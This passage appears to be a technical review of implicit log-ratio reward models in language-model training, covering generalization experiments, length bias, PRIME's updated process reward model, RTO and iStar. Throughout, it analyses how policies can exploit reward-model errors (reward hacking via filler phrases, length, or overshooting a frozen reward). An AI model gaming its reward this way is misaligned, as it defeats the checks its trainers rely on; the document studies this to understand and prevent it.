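The implicit models' accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing because they reversed the difference between agreeing and disagreeing almost every time. The theorem doesn't predict this reversal, but the formula behind it allows it. The tie in the table depends on "yes" and "no" following the same text. In the experiment, the chosen and rejected responses open differently, so one of them may resemble the context of the test response more than the other. If "no" contributed half as much in the table, "certainly"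 would lose 0.42 and "nope" only 0.32, so the wrong answer would rank higher.

Few real reward models would fail this badly. The experimenters trained on eight short sentences for 50 passes and tested on two paraphrases of each kind, so a few tokens could determine the result of every comparison. The result is good evidence that the mechanism operates when nothing is frozen, but it only weakly indicates how large the effect is in ordinary training.

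### Chat and mathematics

The larger experiments used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained one set of reward models on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat preferences, and another on 1,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from RewardMATH. They had GPT-4.1 translate the UltraFeedback test responses into French and Spanish, and paraphrase them with as little overlap in wording as possible. They read 40 of the paraphrases and found that 39 kept the original meaning. They also tested the reward models on mathematics and code from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. The accuracies below are averages over three training runs for each of the six models. The third row from the bottom also averages over the four versions of UltraFeedback.

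| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, held out | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
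| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, held out | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback, original and three variants | 48.1% | 46.1% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

On paraphrased chat responses, the explicit model won all 18 comparisons between models with the same starting point. But paraphrasing lowered scores by about the same amount for both kinds, 6.5 points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit ones. The explicit models already led by about 11 points on the original test set. Razin and colleagues attribute that lead to wording too, since held-out responses also express familiar kinds of content in new words. This explanation is plausible, but the translation results don't fully support it. French responses share few tokens with their English originals,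 so they should hurt the implicit models most, yet the gap on them shrinks to 3 points.

The mathematics results are stronger evidence. Explicit and implicit models trained on RewardMATH both reached 97% on held-out pairs from that dataset. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which also consist of a correct and an incorrect solution, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit models 51.5%. Implicit models trained on chat preferences scored 73.7% on the same pairs. Implicit models were therefore worse at judging new solutions after training on mathematics than after training on chat. This is hard to explain unless the mathematics training tied the reward to features specific to RewardMATH's wording.

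When the test covered a different subject from the training data, however, implicit models usually matched or beat explicit ones. Implicit models trained on chat beat the explicit ones by 22 points on RewardBench mathematics and by nearly 8 on code, and they tied on RewardMATH. Implicit models trained on mathematics beat the explicit ones by 14 points on code but did slightly worse on the chat data, where both kinds scored below 50%. Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit models do well here. Their finding also seems to conflict with that of Lin and colleagues, whose explicit models did better on almost all data from outside the training source, including when the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles. This may be partly because Lin and colleagues moved between datasets of chat and summarization, where the wording changes more than the kind of judgement, and never tested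 mathematics or code.

In the chat setting, Razin and colleagues also trained an implicit model using only the log-probability of the response, with no reference model, and the gap remained. It remained too when the explicit model averaged the representations of every token in the response instead of reading only the last one. They ran both checks on a single 8-billion-parameter model. Although the denominator strongly affects the optimum of training, it apparently isn't what makes these rewards depend on particular words.

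A variant of the explicit model without a dedicated scoring layer supports the same conclusion. The language model reads the response and a question asking whether the answer is correct, and its probability of "Yes" is the reward. This version scored 66.6% on the paraphrased and translated chat data and 91.8% on RewardBench mathematics after training on RewardMATH, compared with 60.2% and 51.5% for the implicit models. Token probabilities can evidently reflect a judgement of meaning, so the problem comes from using the probabilities of the response's own tokens.

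All these tests score complete responses. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes token-level implicit rewards as fitting their training data about as well as explicit ones but often generalizing poorly, and attributes this to the noise in spreading a single final judgment over many tokens. The learning-dynamics formula also gives reason for concern about individual tokens, because the total reward is the sum of their rewards. Errors in those rewards can cancel in the total but still distort the training of a policy that is rewarded for each token separately. Razin and colleagues did not measure errors at the token level.

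### Scoring correct answers without being able to write them

Another explanation for the gap is that an implicit model has to learn something harder. Its reward for a response rises only if its probability of writing that response rises. When checking an answer is easier than finding one, it might seem that an implicit model must learn to find answers, while an explicit model only has to learn to check them.

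Razin and colleagues show that this argument fails, because the log-ratio measures the change in a response's probability, not the probability itself. They prove that an implicit model can score every correct response at least δ higher than every incorrect one even if the total probability of correct responses grows by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ/β equal to 3, the factor is about 20. If the initial model generates a correct response once in a billion attempts, the trained model could separate correct from incorrect responses perfectly and still generate a correct one only once in 50 million attempts.

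They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but computationally hard to find. They generated 1,000 training networks and 200 test networks, each with ten points, and trained a 1-billion-parameter model to rank valid routes above invalid ones. The implicit models reached 99.3% accuracy on the test networks, slightly above the explicit models' 98.0%. When asked to write a route for each network, the implicit models produced no valid routes for either the training or the test networks.

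This shows that the need to generate responses is not a general cause of poor accuracy. It is also a more extreme example than Yuan and colleagues' of a model that scores responses well but generates them poorly. With a KL penalty of equal weight, a policy that perfectly optimized the Hamiltonian-cycle reward would copy the reward model and almost never write a valid route. Accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't measure this problem, because it depends only on which of two given responses scores higher.

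### Length, and who wrote the text

Tests on fixed responses have also produced the most direct evidence of a length bias. In *LaSeR*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to ranking solutions by their summed log-ratio because the sum grows with length, and wrong solutions in reasoning tasks are usually longer than right ones. To illustrate this, they sampled 32 solutions to one problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and tracked the running total of the log-ratio through each. The numerator came from Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, and the denominator came from Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the model it was trained from by reinforcement learning. In every solution, the total rose with the number of tokens, and longer solutions tended to end with higher totals.

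However, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, the numerator model, also wrote the solutions. The total should rise with length on the numerator model's own text whenever the two models differ. If the base model had written the solutions, the totals should have fallen on average. The figure is therefore weak evidence of whether this reward model prefers long text from other sources. A more informative test would use solutions written by neither model, because the formula doesn't determine whether their totals rise or fall.

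The test also shows how regular the rise is. The formula describes only averages, so individual solutions could have fluctuated, but all 32 climbed. Length can therefore dominate the ranking within a small group of answers to the same problem, which is the kind of group policies train on. The test covered only one problem and one pair of models, so it can't establish how common this is.

The same ambiguity affects an earlier result. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found little or no correlation between length and log-ratio on the preference data used for training, but on answers sampled from the DPO model, length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward. The paper presents this as a failure on unfamiliar text. However, the DPO model is the numerator of its own log-ratio, so reward should rise with length on its samples even if the reward has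 no special fault on unfamiliar text. Rafailov and colleagues also used the model's own samples in their regressions on length, so their results can be read the same way.

Their overoptimization paper also contains evidence that the average log-ratio can be negative. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO starts, so those responses resemble its samples. The average log-ratio on them should therefore be negative, and fall further as training moves the model away from the reference. This explains why the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses often both fall during DPO, which had worried some researchers.

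*Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report of a small language model, addresses the length problem by replacing the sum with an average per token in its DPO loss. Yang and colleagues instead compute the log-ratio of one reserved token after the solution has ended, and train it to match the verifier's verdict. Qwen2.5-7B-Base trained with this method scored an average of 79.6% at judging its own mathematics solutions, about the same as the 80.0% of an external reward model with 72 billion parameters. (The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct and on incorrect solutions.) Like the "Yes" probability, this reward is computed from a token that isn't part of the answer. Its drawback is that it gives only one number per response.

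### From a scoring error to an exploit

A reward model can score a lot of text incorrectly without a policy exploiting the errors. Much of the error found in these tests comes from scoring good text too low, such as a correct answer in unfamiliar words. This may narrow a policy's vocabulary, but it isn't reward hacking. An exploit requires the reward model to score some bad text too high and the policy to sample that text often enough for updates to reinforce it.

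The Persona models show why the second condition matters. They give "I lean toward nope" a higher reward than "My response would be certainly". If a policy's rollouts contained only those two sentences, training would push it towards disagreeing, the opposite of the behavior preferred in the data. With the same reward model, and therefore the same accuracy, a policy whose rollouts also included "A truthful reply is yes" could instead learn to agree.

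Searching for high-reward text resembles training more closely than scoring fixed responses does. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes an experiment with beam search, which builds a response while keeping several of the most promising partial versions at each step. On a fixed DPO model, this amounts to searching for text with a high implicit reward. Response length on a summarization dataset increased sharply once the search kept more than five versions. The model's weights did not change, so a wider search was enough to find long, high-scoring text. A policy that samples one token at a time from its own distribution explores much less at each step, but over many updates its distribution can shift toward the same kind of text.

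*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested single tokens using questions that call for a one-word answer, such as what the greatest thing ever is. For each question, it computed the log-ratio between two language models for every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer. Many of the largest values belonged to junk tokens that neither model would ever write, because the log-ratio can be large even when both probabilities are tiny. A token with a probability of one in a billion under one model and one in a trillion under the other has a log-ratio of 6.9, more than twice that of token C in the earlier example.

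To remove junk tokens, they multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the token's two probabilities. In a comparison of Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma 2 2B, Llama then most favoured the answer "Freedom", while Gemma most favoured the marker for bold type and "Love". These preferences don't reflect a judgement about which answer is better. A log-ratio between models from different families also rewards one family's habits over the other's, including its formatting, which matters when such a pair supplies the reward in distillation.

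To test their measures on a known preference, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer such questions with one of ten words, including "obedience" and "hierarchy", and then looked for those words among the ten tokens each measure ranked highest. Weighting the log-ratio by the fine-tuned model's probabilities, or by the average of the two models' probabilities, recovered all ten words. The raw log-ratio and the version weighted by the original model's probabilities each missed some.

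That last failure matters when testing a reward model before a run. A policy usually starts as the reference model, which is the original model in this comparison, so a test set drawn from its early samples can miss preferences that the reward model has, just as it would miss token C. Accuracy on a standard set of pairs is also a limited test. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between a DPO model's accuracy as a judge and the quality of its own responses. They also note that a preference dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible responses, and that many different models can fit it equally well, including some that put most of their probability on responses outside it. Cui and colleagues start from the same fact when they argue for retraining the reward model.

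## PRIME and the case for updating the reward model during training

### The argument and its origins

Cui and colleagues argue for retraining the reward model because of distribution shift. As the policy's outputs move away from the text the reward model was trained on, the scores become less reliable, and updates also reinforce text that scores well by mistake.

Retraining an ordinary PRM during the run would take a great deal of computation. Yuan and colleagues estimate that collecting step labels by sampling completions takes 38.8 times as much computation as training a reward model on whole responses. An implicit PRM doesn't need step labels because it learns from the verifier's outcome labels. It can also start as a copy of the policy, so it needs no separate reward-model training beforehand.

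Retraining the reward model works only if the verifier's verdicts are reliable. Cui and colleagues describe an exact match with a known answer as an unhackable reward. If a policy could produce wrong answers that the verifier accepted, retraining would teach the reward model to favour those answers.

Both halves of the argument predate log-ratio token rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a reward model on people's choices between short clips of an agent's behavior, and kept collecting choices as the agent learned. When they collected choices only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained policies against a fixed reward model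 and used a larger model as the standard of true quality. Past some point, the fixed model's score kept rising while the larger model's score fell. Both papers used explicit reward models, so they show that frozen rewards can be exploited but don't test the log-ratio form.

### One iteration of PRIME

PRIME starts with three copies of one language model, which serve as the policy, the implicit PRM and the reference model. In the main experiments this model is Eurus-2-7B-SFT, which Cui and colleagues made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 230,000 worked answers in mathematics, coding and biomedicine. Because the PRM and the reference model are identical at first, every token's reward is log 1 = 0, and only the verifier's reward affects the first update.

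1. The policy writes four responses to each of 256 prompts.
2. The verifier marks them. A mathematics answer gets 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise, and a program gets the share of tests it passes.
3. A filter drops the prompts that are too easy or too hard for the current policy. It keeps those with an accuracy between 0.2 and 0.8, so a mathematics prompt survives if one, two or three of its four answers are right.
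4. The reward model and the reference model process the remaining responses, and each token receives the reward β log(π_φ/π_ref), with β set to 0.05.
5. The reward model takes a training step on the same responses and their verdicts, using a cross-entropy loss.
6. The algorithm combines the token rewards and the verdicts into an advantage for every token.
7. The policy takes a PPO step. PPO compares each token's new probability with its old one and clips the ratio, which removes the incentive to move a probability far in a single update.

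The order of steps 4 and 5 has a small effect. PRIME computes the token rewards before it updates the reward model on the same responses, so a correction to the reward model reaches the policy one iteration late. The reward model's learning rate is twice the policy's.

Cui and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero in all their experiments. With a fixed reference model and no penalty, the policy that maximizes the log-ratio alone would put all its probability on the response with the highest ratio. Clipping slows the policy's movement toward that optimum but doesn't change the optimum. PRIME therefore relies on the verifier and on retraining the reward model to keep the policy from reaching it.

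### A price for every token

Leaving out an optional discount on later rewards, the advantage of token t is

A_t = Σ_{s≥t} ( r_φ(y_s) − b ) + r_o(y) − m

Here r_φ(y_s) is the log-ratio reward of a single token, r_o(y) is the verdict on the response, and m is the average verdict on the other three responses to the prompt. The baseline b is the average reward per token in those three responses. (The formula that Cui and colleagues print for b omits the division by length, but their description calls the rewards averaged, and their version for GRPO, a related algorithm, does divide by length.)

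A baseline normally leaves the goal of training unchanged, because it doesn't depend on what the policy writes next. But PRIME subtracts b once for every remaining token, so a response that continues for another 100 tokens has another 100b subtracted from its total reward. Since b is the average reward per token in the other responses, an extra token raises the total only if its reward is above that average. If every token had the same reward, whether positive or negative, a response's length would not affect its total.

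Differences in total reward between responses still grow with length. A response that receives 0.001 more than the typical reward per token gains 0.2 over 200 tokens and 1.0 over 1,000 tokens, and 1.0 is the difference in reward between a right and a wrong verdict.

The log-ratio reward can also create a preference for length. Cui and colleagues observe that the reward model can't match the verdicts exactly because its probabilities must add up to one. At best, they write, a response's total reward is r_o + c, where r_o is the verdict and c depends only on the prompt. They say c is harmless because it cancels when the algorithm compares responses to the same prompt, but it cancels fully only if the responses are equally long. Otherwise the baseline spreads c over different numbers of tokens, and part of it remains.

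The remainder c can be large. For the probabilities to add up to one, c must equal −β log E[exp(r_o/β)], where the average is over the reference model's responses. If the reference model gets half of them right, c is about −0.965, so right answers have a total reward of 0.035 and wrong ones −0.965. Suppose there are four rollouts, two right and two wrong, and all are 500 tokens long except one right answer of 1,000 tokens. The average reward per token in the other rollouts is negative, so subtracting it from each token's reward raises the advantage more for longer responses. At the first token, the log-ratio part of the advantage is 0.67 for the short right answer and 1.30 for the long one. If the 1,000-token response is a wrong answer instead, it gets −0.37 while the short wrong answer gets −0.83. In both cases, the longer response gets a higher advantage than the shorter one with the same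 outcome.

This calculation assumes that the reward model has fully learned the verdicts. The effect is absent at the start of a run, when all token rewards are zero. Cui and colleagues publish no curves of response length, so we don't know whether the effect lengthened responses in practice.

### What an update to the reward model corrects

Retraining will stop an exploit only if it lowers the reward of the exploited text. The cross-entropy loss determines when that happens. For one response it is

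L = −r_o log σ(r_φ(y)) − (1 − r_o) log( 1 − σ(r_φ(y)) )

where r_φ(y) is the total reward of the response and σ is the logistic function, which turns that total into a predicted probability of being right. Differentiating with respect to r_φ(y) gives σ(r_φ(y)) − r_o. The total itself is β(log π_φ(y) − log π_ref(y)), and only its first term depends on the weights being trained. A step that reduces the loss therefore moves the weights in the direction

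( r_o − σ(r_φ(y)) ) β ∇ log π_φ(y)

The factor in brackets is the reward model's error. It is positive for right answers, so the update raises their probability, and negative for wrong ones, so their probability falls. At the start of the run, all totals are zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so the error is +0.5 for right answers and −0.5 for wrong ones.

Every token in a response shares the same error, so the update has no information about which step made an answer wrong. A policy trained only on verdicts has the same limitation. A token's reward becomes informative only as the reward model trains on many responses and learns which tokens occur more often in right answers. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) makes the related point that the quality of PRIME's token rewards depends on how well the reward model learns during the run.

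Suppose the policy has learned to use a filler phrase, such as "let me look at this once more", that doesn't help its reasoning. Four rollouts answer the same problem, two correctly and two incorrectly. The phrase adds 0.4 to the total of any response that contains it, and the rest of each response adds nothing. Since σ(0.4) is about 0.60, the error is +0.40 for a right answer with the phrase and −0.60 for a wrong one. The sum of the errors over the rollouts that contain the phrase shows whether the update raises or lowers the phrase's probability under the reward model. The middle column gives the same sums for a phrase that has no reward yet.

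| Rollouts that contain the phrase | Push if the phrase has no reward yet | Push if it already adds 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| both wrong answers | −1.0 | −1.20 |
| both wrong, one right | −0.5 | −0.80 |
| one wrong, one right | 0 | −0.20 |
| one wrong, both right | +0.5 | +0.20 |
| both right answers | +1.0 | +0.80 |
| all four | 0 | −0.40 |

The sums leave out a smaller effect from rollouts without the phrase, whose words compete with the phrase for probability. Including this effect would not change any sign in the table.

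When the phrase appears mostly in wrong answers, the update quickly removes its reward, as Cui and colleagues intend. When it appears equally often in both, a phrase with no reward gains none, and an existing reward slowly shrinks. When it appears mostly in right answers, the update strengthens the reward, even though the phrase contributes nothing. This could easily happen if, for example, the policy uses the phrase just before giving its final answer and many wrong answers hit the length limit before that point. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* warns that the learned scores may capture formatting artifacts and other accidental correlates of success in this way.

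The loop does weaken as the reward spreads the phrase to all the rollouts, because the phrase's presence then stops predicting correctness and the last row of the table applies. The reward for the phrase falls, but only towards zero. At zero, neither the reward model nor the verifier discourages the phrase, and with a KL coefficient of zero, nothing pulls the policy back towards the reference model. Retraining can therefore stop a useless phrase from earning more reward but still leave it in most of the policy's answers.

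The correction also depends on the size of the error. If other features of a wrong answer have already brought its total down to −3, its error is only −0.05, and a filler phrase in it receives almost no correction.

The reward for a phrase is also limited because the reward model can't give it a probability above 1. If the reference model would write a phrase 10% of the time at some point in the text, using it once there can earn at most 0.05 × log 10, or about 0.12. To earn 0.4, a phrase must have a probability below about one in 3,000 under the reference model. Common fillers can therefore earn much only through repetition, while a rare phrase can earn more in a single use. Penalties have no such limit, because the reward model can lower a probability arbitrarily close to zero.

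### Benchmark results and ablations

Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with training on verdicts alone, using four policy-gradient algorithms. They report these averages over seven mathematics and coding benchmarks after 240 training steps. The starting model averaged 28.8. RLOO uses the leave-one-out baseline described above, and REINFORCE is a simpler algorithm without a baseline.

| Algorithm | Verdicts only | With PRIME |
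|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

PRIME does better in every row, but the gap for RLOO, the main comparison, may be too large. The seven scores printed for the verdict-only run average 38.1, not the reported 36.9, so either one of the scores or the average must be wrong. If the scores are right, PRIME's lead is 2.9 points, not 4.1. Individual checkpoints are also noisy. PRIME averaged 36.8 at step 80 and 36.5 at step 160 before reaching 41.0 at step 240. On the competition set AIME 2024, both RLOO runs scored 20.0 at step 240. When Cui and colleagues averaged over 16 samples per problem, PRIME led by 17.3 to 15.4 on AIME and by 49.2 to 43.8 on AMC, another competition set.

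PRIME also kept its advantage in a longer comparison, improving steadily over 800 steps and finishing 3.7% ahead of verdict-only training. With 16 responses per prompt instead of four, its lead was about 4.4%. So training with an updated log-ratio reward can run for several hundred steps without a KL penalty or an obvious collapse. No run of that length used a frozen reward model for comparison.

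One of several other experiments that varied the reward model replaced the fixed reference model with the current policy. This greatly changes the optimum of the log-ratio reward, since the policy no longer gains by overshooting the reward model. Yet the verifier's average score during training was similar for the two versions over about 350 steps. Perhaps the policy never got far enough for the difference to matter, or the verifier's verdicts influenced training much more than the log-ratio reward did. The training score can't show which explanation is right, because two policies can be correct equally often and still use very different words.

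To remove the one-iteration delay, Cui and colleagues also tested a "double-forward" version, which trains the reward model on the new rollouts before using it to score them. The reward model's accuracy on those rollouts rose, as expected after training on their correctness labels, but the policy's training score barely changed. Varying the reward model's size also had little effect. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, reward models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters led to benchmark averages of 32.0, 32.6 and 31.8. Neither a more accurate nor a larger reward model clearly helped the policy, so accuracy may be a poor measure of how useful the token rewards are.

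The most revealing comparison concerns how the algorithm uses the log-ratios. Let q_t be the running total up to token t, and q_T the total for the finished response. With REINFORCE and no discount, PRIME's advantage is

r_o(y) + q_T − q_{t−1}

Cui and colleagues also tried the running total as a baseline, in the place of a value model's forecast, which gives

r_o(y) − q_{t−1}

The two differ only by q_T, the log-ratio of the whole response. At step 240, the baseline version averaged 36.6, compared with 37.8 for PRIME's usual version and 36.0 for verdicts alone.

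This result fits poorly with one of their explanations for PRIME's success. They describe the token rewards as potential-based shaping, but the shaping guarantee requires a final potential of zero, and only the baseline version meets this condition. In these runs, 1.2 of the 1.8 points of improvement came with q_T, the term that can change the policy's objective. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite in their chat experiments, where most of the benefit remained after they removed the final total. The difference in PRIME's case may simply be that the running total makes a poor baseline, because it is on the scale of log-odds while the verdict is 0 or 1.

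### The frozen run

The evidence for updating comes mainly from a comparison of three PRIME runs. For two of them, Cui and colleagues trained a reward model, EurusPRM, before reinforcement learning began. They started from Eurus-2-7B-SFT and trained it on about 500,000 additional examples written by Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. One run kept EurusPRM frozen, and the other updated it. The third run used PRIME's default, a reward model that starts as a copy of Eurus-2-7B-SFT and is updated during reinforcement learning.

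During training, Cui and colleagues paired right and wrong rollouts and measured how often each reward model gave the right one a higher total reward. The frozen EurusPRM started with high accuracy but gradually declined, while both updated models improved. The policy trained with the updated EurusPRM also did better than the one trained with the frozen version, both in training and on the benchmarks. They take these results as confirmation that updating the reward model is "essential" and mitigates reward hacking.

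Updating EurusPRM did help, but the default run beat both of the others by a wide margin, even though its reward model had not been trained beforehand. Training a reward model in advance on half a million examples of other models' writing was apparently worse than skipping that step. Cui and colleagues suggest that a reward model suffers less from distribution shift if it has learned only from the policy's own rollouts. If so, EurusPRM was badly matched to the policy from the start, and the frozen run's weaker result may reflect that mismatch more than the effect of freezing in general.

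A more informative control would freeze the default reward model at, say, step 100, after it has learned from the policy's own rollouts. Cui and colleagues don't report such a run. They argue that the comparison with verdict-only training also shows the effect of updating, because their default reward model gives zero reward until it is updated. A reward model frozen at step 0 would be equivalent to having none. But the comparison shows that a learned token reward helps, and it can't show whether the reward model needs to keep learning after it has become useful.

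The verifier also makes the runs harder to interpret, because it contributes to the advantage in all three. *Stop Summation* (2025), the paper that introduced PURE, says that training with implicit PRMs still relies heavily on such ground-truth rewards. If a policy exploits EurusPRM in ways that make its answers less accurate, it loses reward from the verifier, which limits the damage. The frozen run therefore shows how a stale token reward affects learning alongside a reliable reward, but not what would happen to a policy trained on a frozen log-ratio alone. It also can't show how much of the protection in the default runs came from the verifier and how much from updating.

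Cui and colleagues calculate the reward model's accuracy from the total rewards of finished responses, but the policy learns from individual tokens. A reward model can rank whole answers well and still reward the wrong parts of them. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* reports tests of this kind with the small model Qwen3-0.6B. Choosing the best of several complete answers with an ordinary implicit PRM gave 26.3% accuracy, close to the 28.1% from an alternative trained to judge unfinished answers. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate errors in a solution's steps, the implicit PRM scored only 25.4, compared with 39.1 for the alternative. An updated reward model's rising accuracy on whole responses could hide a similar weakness.

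Even for whole responses, a decline in accuracy has several possible causes. The policy's new answers might differ from EurusPRM's training data, so that EurusPRM makes more mistakes in both directions even if the policy exploited none of them. The pairs might also become harder to judge. As the policy improves, the filter drops problems it now solves reliably and admits harder ones, and the remaining wrong answers may look more like right ones. Or the policy might have learned to write text that EurusPRM scores too highly. Only the last of these is reward hacking, though all three would be reasons to keep updating the reward model.

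These explanations imply different changes in the rewards. If the policy were gaming EurusPRM, its average reward should rise while the verifier's score stalls or falls. Wrong answers in particular should receive higher total rewards than before, and certain words or phrases should account for much of the increase. Unfamiliar text alone would make the rewards noisier without steadily raising them. Cui and colleagues plot accuracy and the verifier's score, but not the token rewards. The September 2025 revision of their paper still contains no analysis of which tokens gained reward.

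### Saturation in runs from base models

Cui and colleagues also ran PRIME directly on base models, skipping the fine-tuning stage. The policy trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B overtook that model's official instruction-tuned version in mathematics within 32 steps, and the one trained from Qwen2.5-32B did the same within 16 steps. But the gains levelled off after about 50 steps. Cui and colleagues suggest that this may be because the responses became less diverse, and they leave the question to future work.

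A loss of diversity would be a particular problem for PRIME because its reward model learns which text predicts success by comparing right and wrong answers. The filter keeps only prompts that produce both. If a policy's four responses to a prompt are nearly identical, they will tend to be all right or all wrong, so fewer prompts will pass the filter. Even when a prompt passes, a phrase that appears in all four responses gives the reward model little to learn from, as in the last row of the table of filler phrases. Updates would continue, but they would contain less and less information.

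The early plateau could come from reward hacking, since a policy that concentrates on a few high-reward patterns would also lose diversity. It could equally come from reinforcement learning on verdicts without a KL penalty, which rewards any reliable route to the answer but does nothing to preserve the others. A verdict-only run from the same base models would help separate these explanations, but Cui and colleagues compare the base-model runs only with PRIME on the fine-tuned model and with the instruction-tuned versions.

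## Other training runs with frozen and updated reward models

Only one of PRIME's comparisons isolates the effect of updating the reward model, and a verifier corrected the policy throughout it. Other groups have trained policies on frozen or updated reward models with different safeguards, on tasks from chat to web shopping. Updating the reward model did not guarantee stable training in their runs. Some frozen reward models failed within a few dozen policy updates, while others remained usable for an entire run.

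### A frozen DPO reward with a KL penalty

Zhong and colleagues call their method Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO). Its reward for each token, computed with a frozen DPO model, is

β₁ log( π_dpo / π_ref ) − β₂ log( π / π_ref )

Here π_dpo is the DPO model and π is the current policy. The last token also receives β₃ times an explicit reward model's score for the whole response. In the main experiment, β₁ is 0.05, β₂ is 0.01 and β₃ is 1.

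The second term is a KL penalty, which PRIME's runs lacked. RTO could therefore succeed with a frozen reward even if Cui and colleagues are right about runs without a penalty. But this penalty is weak compared with the log-ratio: in the earlier notation, k is 0.05/0.01 = 5. If the formula above were the whole reward, the optimum would lie far beyond the DPO model, and token C in the three-token example would take more than 99.9% of the probability. The explicit score is probably the stronger safeguard. Before the PPO code normalizes the reward, one point of this score counts as much as 20 units of summed log-ratio, the same relative weight that PRIME gives a verdict.

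The main experiment started from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and used chat prompts from UltraFeedback. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with and without an adjustment for answer length, and on Arena-Hard, with and without an adjustment for style.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted | Arena-Hard, raw | Arena-Hard, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.6 | 13.2 | 8.9 | 9.2 |
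| DPO | 12.2 | 17.4 | 13.8 | 13.2 |
| PPO, explicit reward only | 12.9 | 19.5 | 15.6 | 16.2 |
| RTO | 22.5 | 27.0 | 21.4 | 20.3 |

RTO beat the DPO model that supplied its token rewards by almost 10 points on adjusted AlpacaEval 2, so the policy did more than copy its reward model. RTO also matched PPO's performance with an eighth of the data, but that comparison isn't fully controlled, because the PPO run used an explicit reward model with 8 billion parameters and RTO used one with 1 billion. A better-controlled test kept RTO's rewards but gave them at the end of each sentence. The adjusted scores fell to 23.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 19.0 on Arena-Hard, which were lower than with token-by-token rewards but higher than with a single reward at the end of the response.

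Zhong and colleagues don't report response lengths, but AlpacaEval's length adjustment provides weak evidence about them. The adjustment usually raises a model's score when its answers are shorter than the comparison model's. It raised RTO's score by 4.6 points and PPO's by 6.6, so RTO's answers may have been somewhat longer than PPO's, but there is no sign of runaway length. Training capped responses at 1,024 tokens. Because further training brought little gain, it lasted only one pass through the data, which might not have given a slow exploit time to develop.

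Another experiment, on summarizing Reddit posts, comes closer to testing a frozen log-ratio alone, because its listed settings include no weight for an explicit score. With β₁ at 0.1 and β₂ at 0.05, k is 2, which still favours overshooting. GPT-4 preferred RTO's summaries to the DPO model's in 61% of 100 comparisons, and to the starting model's in 67%. Each percentage has a standard error of about 5 points.

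After about 240 updates, RTO's average DPO reward was roughly 0.4, compared with −0.2 when the policy received the same reward only at the end of each summary. The reference model's own text can't have a positive average, so the RTO policy had moved towards text that the DPO model favours. Zhong and colleagues don't give the average reward of the DPO model's own summaries, so we can't tell whether the policy had overshot. The run does show that a policy can improve for a few hundred updates on a frozen log-ratio with a moderate penalty and no verifier.

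### Updated rewards for each step of an agent

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* introduces iStar, which trains agents that take many actions before learning whether they have succeeded. In WebShop, for example, an agent searches a simulated online shop and buys a product that matches a user's instructions. A step consists of everything the agent writes in one turn, including its reasoning and the action it chooses. The reward for step a_t is

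r(a_t) = β log( π_φ(a_t | o_1, …, o_t, x) / π_old(a_t | o_1, …, o_t, x) )

where x is the task, o_1 to o_t are the agent's observations so far, and π_old is the policy that wrote the rollouts. The implicit PRM π_φ keeps learning during the run. After each batch of rollouts, the algorithm pairs successful episodes with failed ones and trains π_φ on the pairs with a DPO loss.

The policy's advantage has two parts:

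A(a_t) = A_E + α A_S(a_t)

A_E comes from the outcome of the whole episode, and A_S comes from the reward of the single step. The GRPO-based version subtracts the group's average from each and divides by the group's standard deviation. The weight α is 1, and there is no KL penalty.

The current policy is in the denominator and each step gets credit only for its own reward, so the earlier formulas create no incentive for the policy to overshoot the reward model. Dividing by the standard deviation changes this slightly. The reward scale β cancels out of the step advantage, so a smaller β can't weaken the step signal directly. The signal also doesn't fade as the two models converge, because the division enlarges even tiny differences between steps, so the policy could be learning from noise late in a run.

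The paper compares iStar with PRIME and with RLOO using only outcome rewards. Results for the 7-billion-parameter models are averages over three runs, while those for the 1.5-billion-parameter model come from one. In the VisualSokoban puzzle, the agent sees an image of a room and must push boxes onto targets.

| Method | WebShop success, 7B | WebShop success, 1.5B | VisualSokoban success, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
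| RLOO | 77.4% | 71.9% | 86.3% |
| PRIME | 81.5% | 74.2% | not tested |
| iStar | 86.5% | 80.5% | 91.7% |

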